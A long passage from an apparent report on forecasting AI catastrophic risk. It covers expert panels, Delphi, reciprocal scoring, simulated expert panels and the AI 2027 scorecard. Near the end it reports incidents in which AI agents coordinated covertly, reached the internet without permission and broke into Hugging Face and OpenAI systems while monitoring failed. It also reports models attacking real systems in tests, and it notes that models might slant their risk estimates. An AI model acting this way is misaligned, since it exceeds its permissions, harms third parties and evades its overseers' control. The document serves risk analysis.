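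Results for performance weighting outside Cooke's method are mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) reports that performance weights improved combinations of computer models that forecast US COVID-19 deaths, but not combinations that included human judgement. Economists have long found simple averages hard to beat, partly because errors in estimating the weights cancel out the benefit. A panel on AI should probably publish its equal-weighted result alongside any performance-weighted one. If the two differ widely, readers will know that the answer depends on the seed questions.

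### Delphi, IDEA and the effects of discussion

Experts can also revise their answers before anybody combines them. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the *Delphi* method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or confident member. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

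The *IDEA* protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows more open discussion. Experts first research and answer the question alone. They then see one another's answers, compare evidence, and clear up differences over what the question means. They don't have to reach a consensus. Each expert gives a second answer in private, and the facilitator averages the second answers.

Suppose that after a discussion Ines moves to 5%, Jonas stays at 10% and Kofi drops to 20%. The mean falls from 17% to 12%, and the panel looks more certain. If Kofi dropped because Ines described a safeguard he had not known about, the new figure is better. If he only wanted to be closer to the others, the panel has lost information and is more confident than it should be.

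Experiments on letting people see each other's estimates have had mixed results. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Delphi also beat ordinary group meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Few of these studies separated the effect of anonymity from that of the repeated rounds. In a 2011 study at ETH Zurich, 144 students estimated facts about Switzerland over five rounds. Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective accuracy did not improve. They saw only numbers, whereas Delphi and IDEA panels also exchange reasons, which may be why those methods do better.

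Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence of what another panel would have estimated. Lorenz and Fritz compare two human panels that estimated how much AI models of different abilities would help someone develop malware. Both panels went through two rounds, yet their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. Running two separate panels is expensive, but it exposes uncertainty that discussion within one panel can hide.

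### What the Good Judgment Project found

The largest test of teams, training and track records was a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The questions were about world events, and most had answers within a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It had thousands of volunteers, whom it randomly assigned to work alone or in teams, with or without training.

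Training that took about an hour improved Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%, depending on the year. In the first year, teams were on average 23% more accurate than people who worked alone. The project put the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams and gave people with better records more weight in its combined forecasts. About 70% of superforecasters kept their rank the following year, far more than expected by chance. By the second year the project's forecasts beat those of an official control group by 78%, but training, teams, weighting and extremising all contributed to that result, so the effect of weighting alone cannot be determined from it.

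Some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from effort. In an experiment described in *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 17 superforecasters to forecast ten short-term outcomes, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They were clearly more accurate than ordinary participants, but they also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with about 41 for participants with a similar incentive.

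Track records also take time to build. A participant in the project writes in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and that getting through that many took the project nine months. An AI panel could build a track record on questions about the next year, but would still have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting a catastrophe.

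### Reciprocal scoring

If the outcome won't be known in time to score forecasts, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In *reciprocal scoring*, they divide forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If the other group's median for the blackout is 6%, Jonas is 4 percentage points away, Ines 5 and Kofi 34, so Kofi gets by far the worst score even if the blackout later happens.

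The method relies on separated groups finding the truth easiest to agree on. Karger and colleagues show that this is not guaranteed. Suppose three people must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do the research and say 500 million, or all skip it and say zero. In either case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters will make an honest effort if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the research, and if everyone who does it expects to reach the same answer. They recommend choosing forecasters with strong track records and keeping teams anonymous so that friends cannot coordinate.

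In the first test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people forecast ten short-term outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), or on chance. The first two groups had almost the same median error, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. The result is encouraging, but the panel was already known to forecast well, so the test does not show how reciprocal scoring performs when the target group is wrong.

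A second test comes closer to that case. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how 13 policies would change the totals. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly for 2020 (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is identical). But their combined median forecast for 2020 was too low, at 280,000 deaths compared with a reported total of just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who foresaw the higher totals would probably have earned less than one who made the same error as the others.

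Forecasters may notice this incentive. Seven of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecasts, for long-range questions about human extinction. Shared errors are a greater danger on these questions because no outcome will be available to reveal them and the forecasters have probably read the same few reports. Organisers could reduce this danger by drawing the groups from different professions and by including questions that will soon have answers, without telling forecasters which questions will be scored against events. A high score on the extinction questions would still show only that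 a forecaster can predict other forecasters' answers.

### Language models as simulated experts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of skills. Some researchers therefore ask language models to act as the experts.

Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and ran Delphi rounds with another model as facilitator. To check accuracy, they hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other scores. The estimates depended heavily on the panels knowing the agents' names. With the names and benchmark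 hidden, the estimates were no better than noise on two of the three benchmarks.

On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. The model is therefore a plausible substitute for a panel, but the panels' answers may also be wrong.

When one model plays all five roles, its answers are not independent opinions. In another comparison, first-round answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the facilitator's feedback, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A simulated panel may therefore look unanimous mainly because one model wrote all the answers. The roles' stated ranges were also too narrow to take literally, since they contained the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of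 cases.

Using several models makes Cooke's weights relevant again. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong, and that weighting models by their performance on seed questions helped more when some models were unreliable.

A simulated panel is also easy to question and rerun. When the models' estimates of ransom payments were far below the human ones, Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous. It was meant to cover only victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average payment by 30%, the share of victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, most of the gap disappeared.

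Rewording cannot solve what Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call "epistemic circularity", which arises because the tool that estimates the danger is built in the same way as the systems it assesses. If developers generally underestimate some ability of language models, the models have probably learned the same mistake from their training data. A model trained on published expert forecasts may repeat them, in which case its agreement with the experts is not independent evidence. A more capable model might also recognise that it is helping to judge systems like itself and slant its answers. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight and testing the estimates more rigorously.

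The easiest test is to make live forecasts on near-term questions and record the exact model and instructions used. For a question like the blackout, it would be sensible to use the panel to look for ambiguous wording and arguments that Ines, Jonas and Kofi had missed, and to publish its estimate separately instead of averaging it in as a fourth expert's.

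## AI forecasts by expert panels and scenario writers, checked against outcomes

Several groups published AI forecasts long enough ago that some of the outcomes are now known. These outcomes concern test scores, revenues, laboratory results and security failures, not catastrophes, but they help show how well the forecasters understood the steps that might lead to one.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about risks to humanity by 2100. One aim was to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*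 reports the scores.

Both groups expected too little of AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
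| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single observation. Any one of them favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of between two and four, which is modest evidence that the experts had a better idea of where AI was heading. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a factor of about 65.

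The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which was more accurate for AI than for climate.

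Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. An AI indicator based on this overall result would not reflect the experts' advantage on AI.

Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did not beat simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

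The Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasting "no change" scores well on such questions, but it could never have anticipated Olympiad gold. As with forecasts of war, separately scoring the cases where something new happened would better show how useful the forecasters are for warnings.

### Weighting experts by their track record

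The tournament found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. This has a direct consequence for anyone who wants to give better forecasters more weight. The effect of weighting on an average is

weighted average − plain average = r × (spread of weights ÷ average weight) × spread of estimates,

where r is the correlation between weights and estimates, and the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose participants' estimates of some risk have a spread of 10 percentage points, and the weights vary by as much as their own average. If r is zero, weighting changes nothing. If r is 0.15, the estimate moves by 1.5 points.

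Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer people. With weights this uneven, a panel of 169 is only as statistically stable as an equally weighted panel of about 85. Weighting this panel by short-run accuracy would therefore have made its estimate of long-term risks noisier without changing it much.

Forecasting skill could still be relevant to these risks despite this finding. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 could go undetected by chance. The 38 questions also measure skill poorly, since the earlier estimate was that it takes about 100 to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15.

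On the near-term questions, forecasters who think extinction is likely did about as well as those who think it is very unlikely, so neither side can dismiss the other as bad forecasters. Even a strong correlation between near-term accuracy and views on extinction would show only what good short-range forecasters believe about extinction, not whether they are right.

Track records also call for caution because people who habitually expect little change will score well if little changes on most of the questions. Those people would be poor judges of a sudden break with the past, which an AI catastrophe would probably involve. A panel could reduce this problem by including more questions on which large changes are plausible.

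The next answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would again favour the experts. The two groups would differ little in accuracy if the answer is "no".

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Panels can also be wrong about what AI can already do. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%.

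Participants then estimated the same risk under 13 scenarios about AI's abilities. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists by early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virus experiments. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5%, five times the initial estimate.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match it. Another scenario required strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats, and AI had probably met that condition too.

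The 0.3% estimate therefore rested partly on a mistaken view of AI, and this was clear before 2028. Because the panel had stated how its estimate depended on the test, the publisher could see at once that the panel's own reasoning now implied 1.5%. The publisher could not have worked this out from a single unconditional probability.

It is less clear whether 1.5% was a better estimate. People who imagine AI passing a hard test years early may also assume that AI is improving quickly in every other way. If it passes the test without those other improvements, the risk should rise by less than they said.

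A later survey by the Institute somewhat supports this doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. By then o3 had passed the threshold, yet the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new definition was slightly broader, since $1 trillion in damage also counted. The panels had different mixes of people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests either that the forecasters had not taken in the news about o3 or that the first panel had overstated how much the test mattered.

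Forecasters in the same survey also predicted the results of a laboratory trial of *uplift*, the extra success that AI gives people at a harmful task. This time they overestimated AI. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%.

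Biology panels underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. These errors partly cancel out in an estimate of epidemic risk, so a panel could arrive at a reasonable number for the wrong reasons. An indicator based only on test scores could also have risen sharply in April 2025 without much change in what beginners could do.

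Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be reasonable, because novices using mid-2025 models are only one possible source of an outbreak, and the question also covered laboratory accidents.

The forecasters were more willing to react to future trials. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could be too high or too low, and repeating the trial would show which much sooner than counting epidemics could.

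Epidemic counts would also be hard to interpret because precautions may prevent some epidemics. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material.

### Two panels with very different numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities from a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risk, run from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Assuming "pragmatic" precautions,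 five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

Experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel, gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, which implies about 15% by 2031. They also gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies about 31% by then.

At first sight the two panels seem to contradict each other, but they were answering different questions.

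| | Delphi study | LEAP harm question |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Money | At least $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other harms that count | Seven kinds, including harm to democracy, privacy and the environment | None |
| Must be a single event | No | Yes |
| Precautions | Two specified scenarios | Whatever happens |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

The Delphi study did not collect estimates of the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe. That chance depends on how much the risks overlap. If they overlap fully, so that any catastrophe from a less likely risk is also one from the most likely risk, the chance equals the highest individual estimate, which is 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

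If the risks are independent, the chances of avoiding each one have to be multiplied. Saeri and colleagues give figures of 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8% for the five risks they rank as most severe. Another 13 are at 10% or more, and the other six are at 5% or more. The chance of avoiding all of them is therefore at most

0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.834 × 0.872 × 0.9¹³ × 0.95⁶ = 0.07.

That leaves at least a 93% chance of one or more catastrophes by September 2030. The same calculation gives at least about 80% for the scenario with precautions.

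| Chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030 | No further precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Risks overlap fully | 21.5% | 12% |
| Risks are independent | At least 93% | At least about 80% |

LEAP's figure of about 15% by 2031 lies between the two full-overlap figures. If the risks are independent, the panels differ by a factor of five or six. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and their categories also overlap by design. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The experts' answers therefore likely imply a figure well below 93%, but nobody can calculate it without asking them about combinations of risks.

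The Delphi panel's 24 probabilities add up to at least 2.5, so the experts in effect expected that, without further precautions, two or three of the risks would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. This expected number doesn't depend on how much the risks overlap. If none of them caused a catastrophe by then, that would be strong evidence against the panel if the risks were independent, but very weak evidence if they overlapped fully, because the panel would then have given that result a 78.5% chance.

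Even with full overlap, the panels may not really agree, because LEAP's event has a much lower death threshold. A single accident that killed 60 people would count for LEAP but would fall far short of a Delphi catastrophe. LEAP also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability at 0.3% by 2030.

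LEAP's two death thresholds are 50 and roughly 800 million. If the probability falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in deaths, LEAP's answers imply about a 1.5% chance of an AI event that kills a million people by around 2030. This estimate is crude, partly because some of the 15% comes from events that do $100 billion of damage but kill few people. But if the Delphi experts mainly had deaths in mind, the two panels disagree by a factor of more than ten.

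If they had money in mind, the disagreement could be small or even disappear. Under the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group that took part in the study, experts were instructed to use whichever kind of harm was most severe. The harm did not have to come from one event, so losses from ordinary fraud could add up to a catastrophe over five years.

Cybercrime could push AI-caused losses past $100 billion without a single event that most people would call a catastrophe. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025. If AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating for the other years gives about $170 billion for 2026–2030, and the AI-caused total would pass $100 billion if AI caused about 60% of that. Whether the forecast came true could therefore depend on what share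 of each fraud a scorer attributed to AI.

The published figures also use different kinds of average. If eight of ten experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. A mean from one panel can therefore be far above a median from another even if the two panels hold identical views. The Delphi experts also rated only risks in their own areas, and as few as 34 people rated some risks. Many of the experts had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried and are not proven forecasters.

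The simplest way to find out how much the panels really disagree would be to ask each one the other's question. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to average the two results or treat either as confirming the other.

Cybercrime may also offer the first test of LEAP's forecasts about harm. The experts' median forecast for 2026 is $25 billion in losses if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, they would reach $27 billion in 2026 and $87 billion in 2031. The experts' median for 2031 is $70 billion even if AI progress is rapid, so they expect growth to slow. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than the trend, so it is worth checking whether the forecast of slower growth is.

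### How reality compares with *AI 2027*

The non-profit AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story contains many dated figures that can be compared with actual events.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures progress as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. If something predicted to take six months takes twelve, the pace is 50%. Overall progress on the measurable predictions was about 65%, averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions would give 75% to 84%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The AI Futures Project sensibly prefers categories because it regards computing power as less informative than what AI can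 do with it, but this choice lowers the result by at least ten points.

The scenario's capability predictions were mostly too fast. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. AI also sped up AI software research less than predicted, which the authors now attribute mainly to overestimating the speed-up at the start. The commercial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

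On one measure, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version is scored. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. This length grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer test of the published forecast because readers saw that graph.

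In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, up from 65%. The update also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. Old benchmarks may reveal little about progress in 2026, but because the list of predictions changed, the higher figure does not clearly show that AI progress sped up.

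Predictions about safety and security followed a different pattern:

| *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| By late 2025, AI is a good hacker and could help terrorists to design biological weapons | The authors judge AI strong at assisting hackers and the biological prediction on track |
| In 2025, AI in ordinary use no longer behaves as shockingly as in 2023–2024 unless users provoke it | The "MechaHitler" incident may be a counterexample, though users partly prompted it |
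| In early 2027, AI can find and exploit many software flaws by itself | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws about a year earlier |
| By mid-2026, the leading company is secure against criminal groups and insiders | The authors think Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached this level |

In the last three rows, reality was arguably more dangerous than the scenario. But the scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which would have intensified the race with the United States. The authors see no sign that this has happened.

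An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, including the one about software flaws. Its 2026 scorecard lists 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 are "emerging", and nine cannot yet be tested. So 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, are at least on schedule. Leaving out the emerging and untestable ones raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%, so the scenario's apparent accuracy depends heavily on whether those 22 predictions are counted.

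The tracker's main conclusion is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The discovery of software flaws supports this, since by the tracker's measure it came at about twice the predicted pace while most capability measures lagged. But finding flaws is itself a capability, so the case may show only that SWE-bench was a poor guide to hacking ability. The scorecard also lists only four predictions as behind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most capability predictions are running late.

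Part of the contrast may come from the form of the predictions. A benchmark score of 74.5% is below 85%, but a grader has to judge whether AI offers "substantial help" to terrorists. The grade for that biological prediction was based partly on decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to raise their own risk levels, which are not themselves harms. Some statements also had little chance of being wrong. For example, the description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it was published, according to its writers.

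In a fairer comparison, graders who had not written the same vague predictions would score them along with invented predictions of the same kind. If the graders marked most of the invented ones as "on track" too, the scenario's good qualitative record would be little evidence of forecasting skill.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose participants expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, according to the AI Futures Project. The actual score was 81%. The participants also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. In 2022, by contrast, forecasters underestimated progress on every benchmark in the table above. No single correction, such as raising every forecast, would have improved all of these predictions.

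The scenario writers apply this pace to the rest of their story. At 65% of the predicted pace, the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. This assumes that everything progresses at the same pace, but AI that finds software flaws arrived early, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. A government that delayed its cyber defences because benchmarks were improving more slowly than predicted would have been unprepared for that AI.

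The scenario's most important claim is still largely untested. Epoch AI describes the worldview behind it as one in which automating AI research causes a surge in capabilities, which then creates a range of dangers. Forecasts of revenue or computing power in 2025 could be accurate whether or not that surge happens. A measured acceleration in AI progress as AI does more of the research would be better evidence, but the scenario's writers expected it would be hard to be highly confident either way by the end of 2026.

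## Clocks, company grades and incident counts compared with events

*AI 2027* gave dates for its forecasts, so anyone could check them against what happened. Clocks, company grades and incident counts seldom come with dates, but two disclosures in 2026 make it possible to compare them with events too. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and in October, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

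### How IMD sets the AI Safety Clock

IMD, the Swiss business school, sets its clock by tracking language models, chips, agents, robots, weapons and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. It weighs these against laws, official guidelines and the developers' own safety policies. The published method contains no formula for converting the result into minutes, so an outsider with the same evidence could not work out what the clock should read.

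IMD (2025) reviewed the readings from the clock's first year, and a later announcement added the move of March 2026.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Starting point: rapid advances in language models, first experiments with agents, little effect on the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, stronger Chinese models, no unified regulation, closer ties between AI companies and the military |
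| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek's, more agents, US deregulation, companies putting sales before safety |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models, large companies adopting agents, AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four flagship models in 25 days, agents in everyday office software, AI in robots and weapons |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes on 5 September 2026, and no later move seems to have followed, so IMD has moved it four times, always forward. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre behind the clock, says effective regulation could slow or even reverse it. The EU had begun to enforce its AI Act by March 2026, but IMD still moved the clock forward, noting that the United States was loosening its own rules. IMD has not said how much regulation would move it back.

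The clock has never moved backward, so nobody can compare what follows backward moves with what follows forward ones. Anyone could also approximate the readings from the date alone, since a straight line that starts at 28 minutes in September 2024 and falls by 0.6 minutes a month comes within about a minute of all five. Danger may really have risen that steadily, and any series that only falls will look a little like a straight line. Still, the readings have so far given readers little information beyond the date.

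The clock would be wrong if its hand kept moving forward while danger fell, or stayed still while danger jumped. Showing either would require an outside judgement of danger, because a year without harm would not contradict IMD's descriptions of midnight. IMD has described midnight as the point at which uncontrolled AI could do significant harm, and also as the moment when such AI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests.

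### The Doomsday Clock in 1962

IMD took its idea from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. The Bulletin has moved its clock in both directions, and in 1991, as the Cold War ended, it set the hand back to 17 minutes to midnight.

The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many historians regard that crisis as the most dangerous episode of the Cold War. The Bulletin had moved the clock back from two minutes to seven in 1960. It next moved the clock in 1963, back to 12 minutes, after the two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

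The Bulletin defends its clock by saying that it tracks lasting conditions rather than short crises, and that this crisis was over within weeks and led to safer arrangements. That is reasonable, but the clock should then be judged on whether crises are more common when the hand is close to midnight. The worst crisis came after the hand had moved away from midnight. A single crisis is weak evidence against the clock, but there is little other evidence to test it with.

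Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) reports that the Bulletin set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. The reasons included the nuclear arms race, climate change, synthetic "mirror" organisms and AI. Nobody can tell how much of the four-second move was due to AI. A new arms treaty could move the clock back even in a year when AI became more dangerous.

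### The July break-in, date by date

Hugging Face runs a widely used online library of AI models and datasets. The table combines the account of the victim, Hugging Face, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with that of the developer, OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They were taking a test of hacking ability and looked for the answers elsewhere.

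| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | One reaches the internet without permission | In late May an OpenAI team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the internal service | Nothing recorded |
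| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the service; by 8 July they are online again | OpenAI opens a security incident on 5 July and rebuilds the service, but the leaders of the response do not know about the messages |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face login details, break in and spread through its servers | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 13–16 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion, discloses it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible |
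| 19–21 July | Agents gain full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July starts an investigation; OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and discloses its part on 21 July |

The known damage was small. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. The event would count for little in a record of realised harm. It was much more serious as a near miss, because the agents worked together against outside systems for days before their developer understood what they were doing. This arguably met the endpoint suggested earlier for precursor analysis, which was an agent remaining outside its developer's control for more than a day.

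Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 68 days after the first note. But some OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem in May, so a scorer has to choose a date for the event. An indicator that rose in June would have given a month's warning of the break-in but been late for the behaviour that led to it.

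The record of what happened also changed over several weeks. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models that had escaped from a test. A week later it added that they had used accounts on four other services. Only the August report traced the behaviour back to May. Anyone who stopped updating the record at the end of July would have dated the start about two months too late.

When OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that two measures had risen during the run: how often agents probed systems outside their task, and how often they sent one another unauthorised messages. These measures are much closer to the cause of the break-in than anything on a clock's dashboard. But OpenAI had first improved its monitor using what it learned from the investigation, so this back-test does not show that staff watching the same measures in June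 would have seen the rise.

### Anthropic's disclosures from July to October

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's model Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Human error therefore explains part of what happened, though perhaps not all of it. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them.

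Anthropic judged these cases misaligned but narrow. In each one, a single copy of Claude acted, and it neither tried to coordinate with other agents nor hid what it did. These three facts distinguish the cases from one like OpenAI's, or at least from a worse one, but a count of incidents would not record them.

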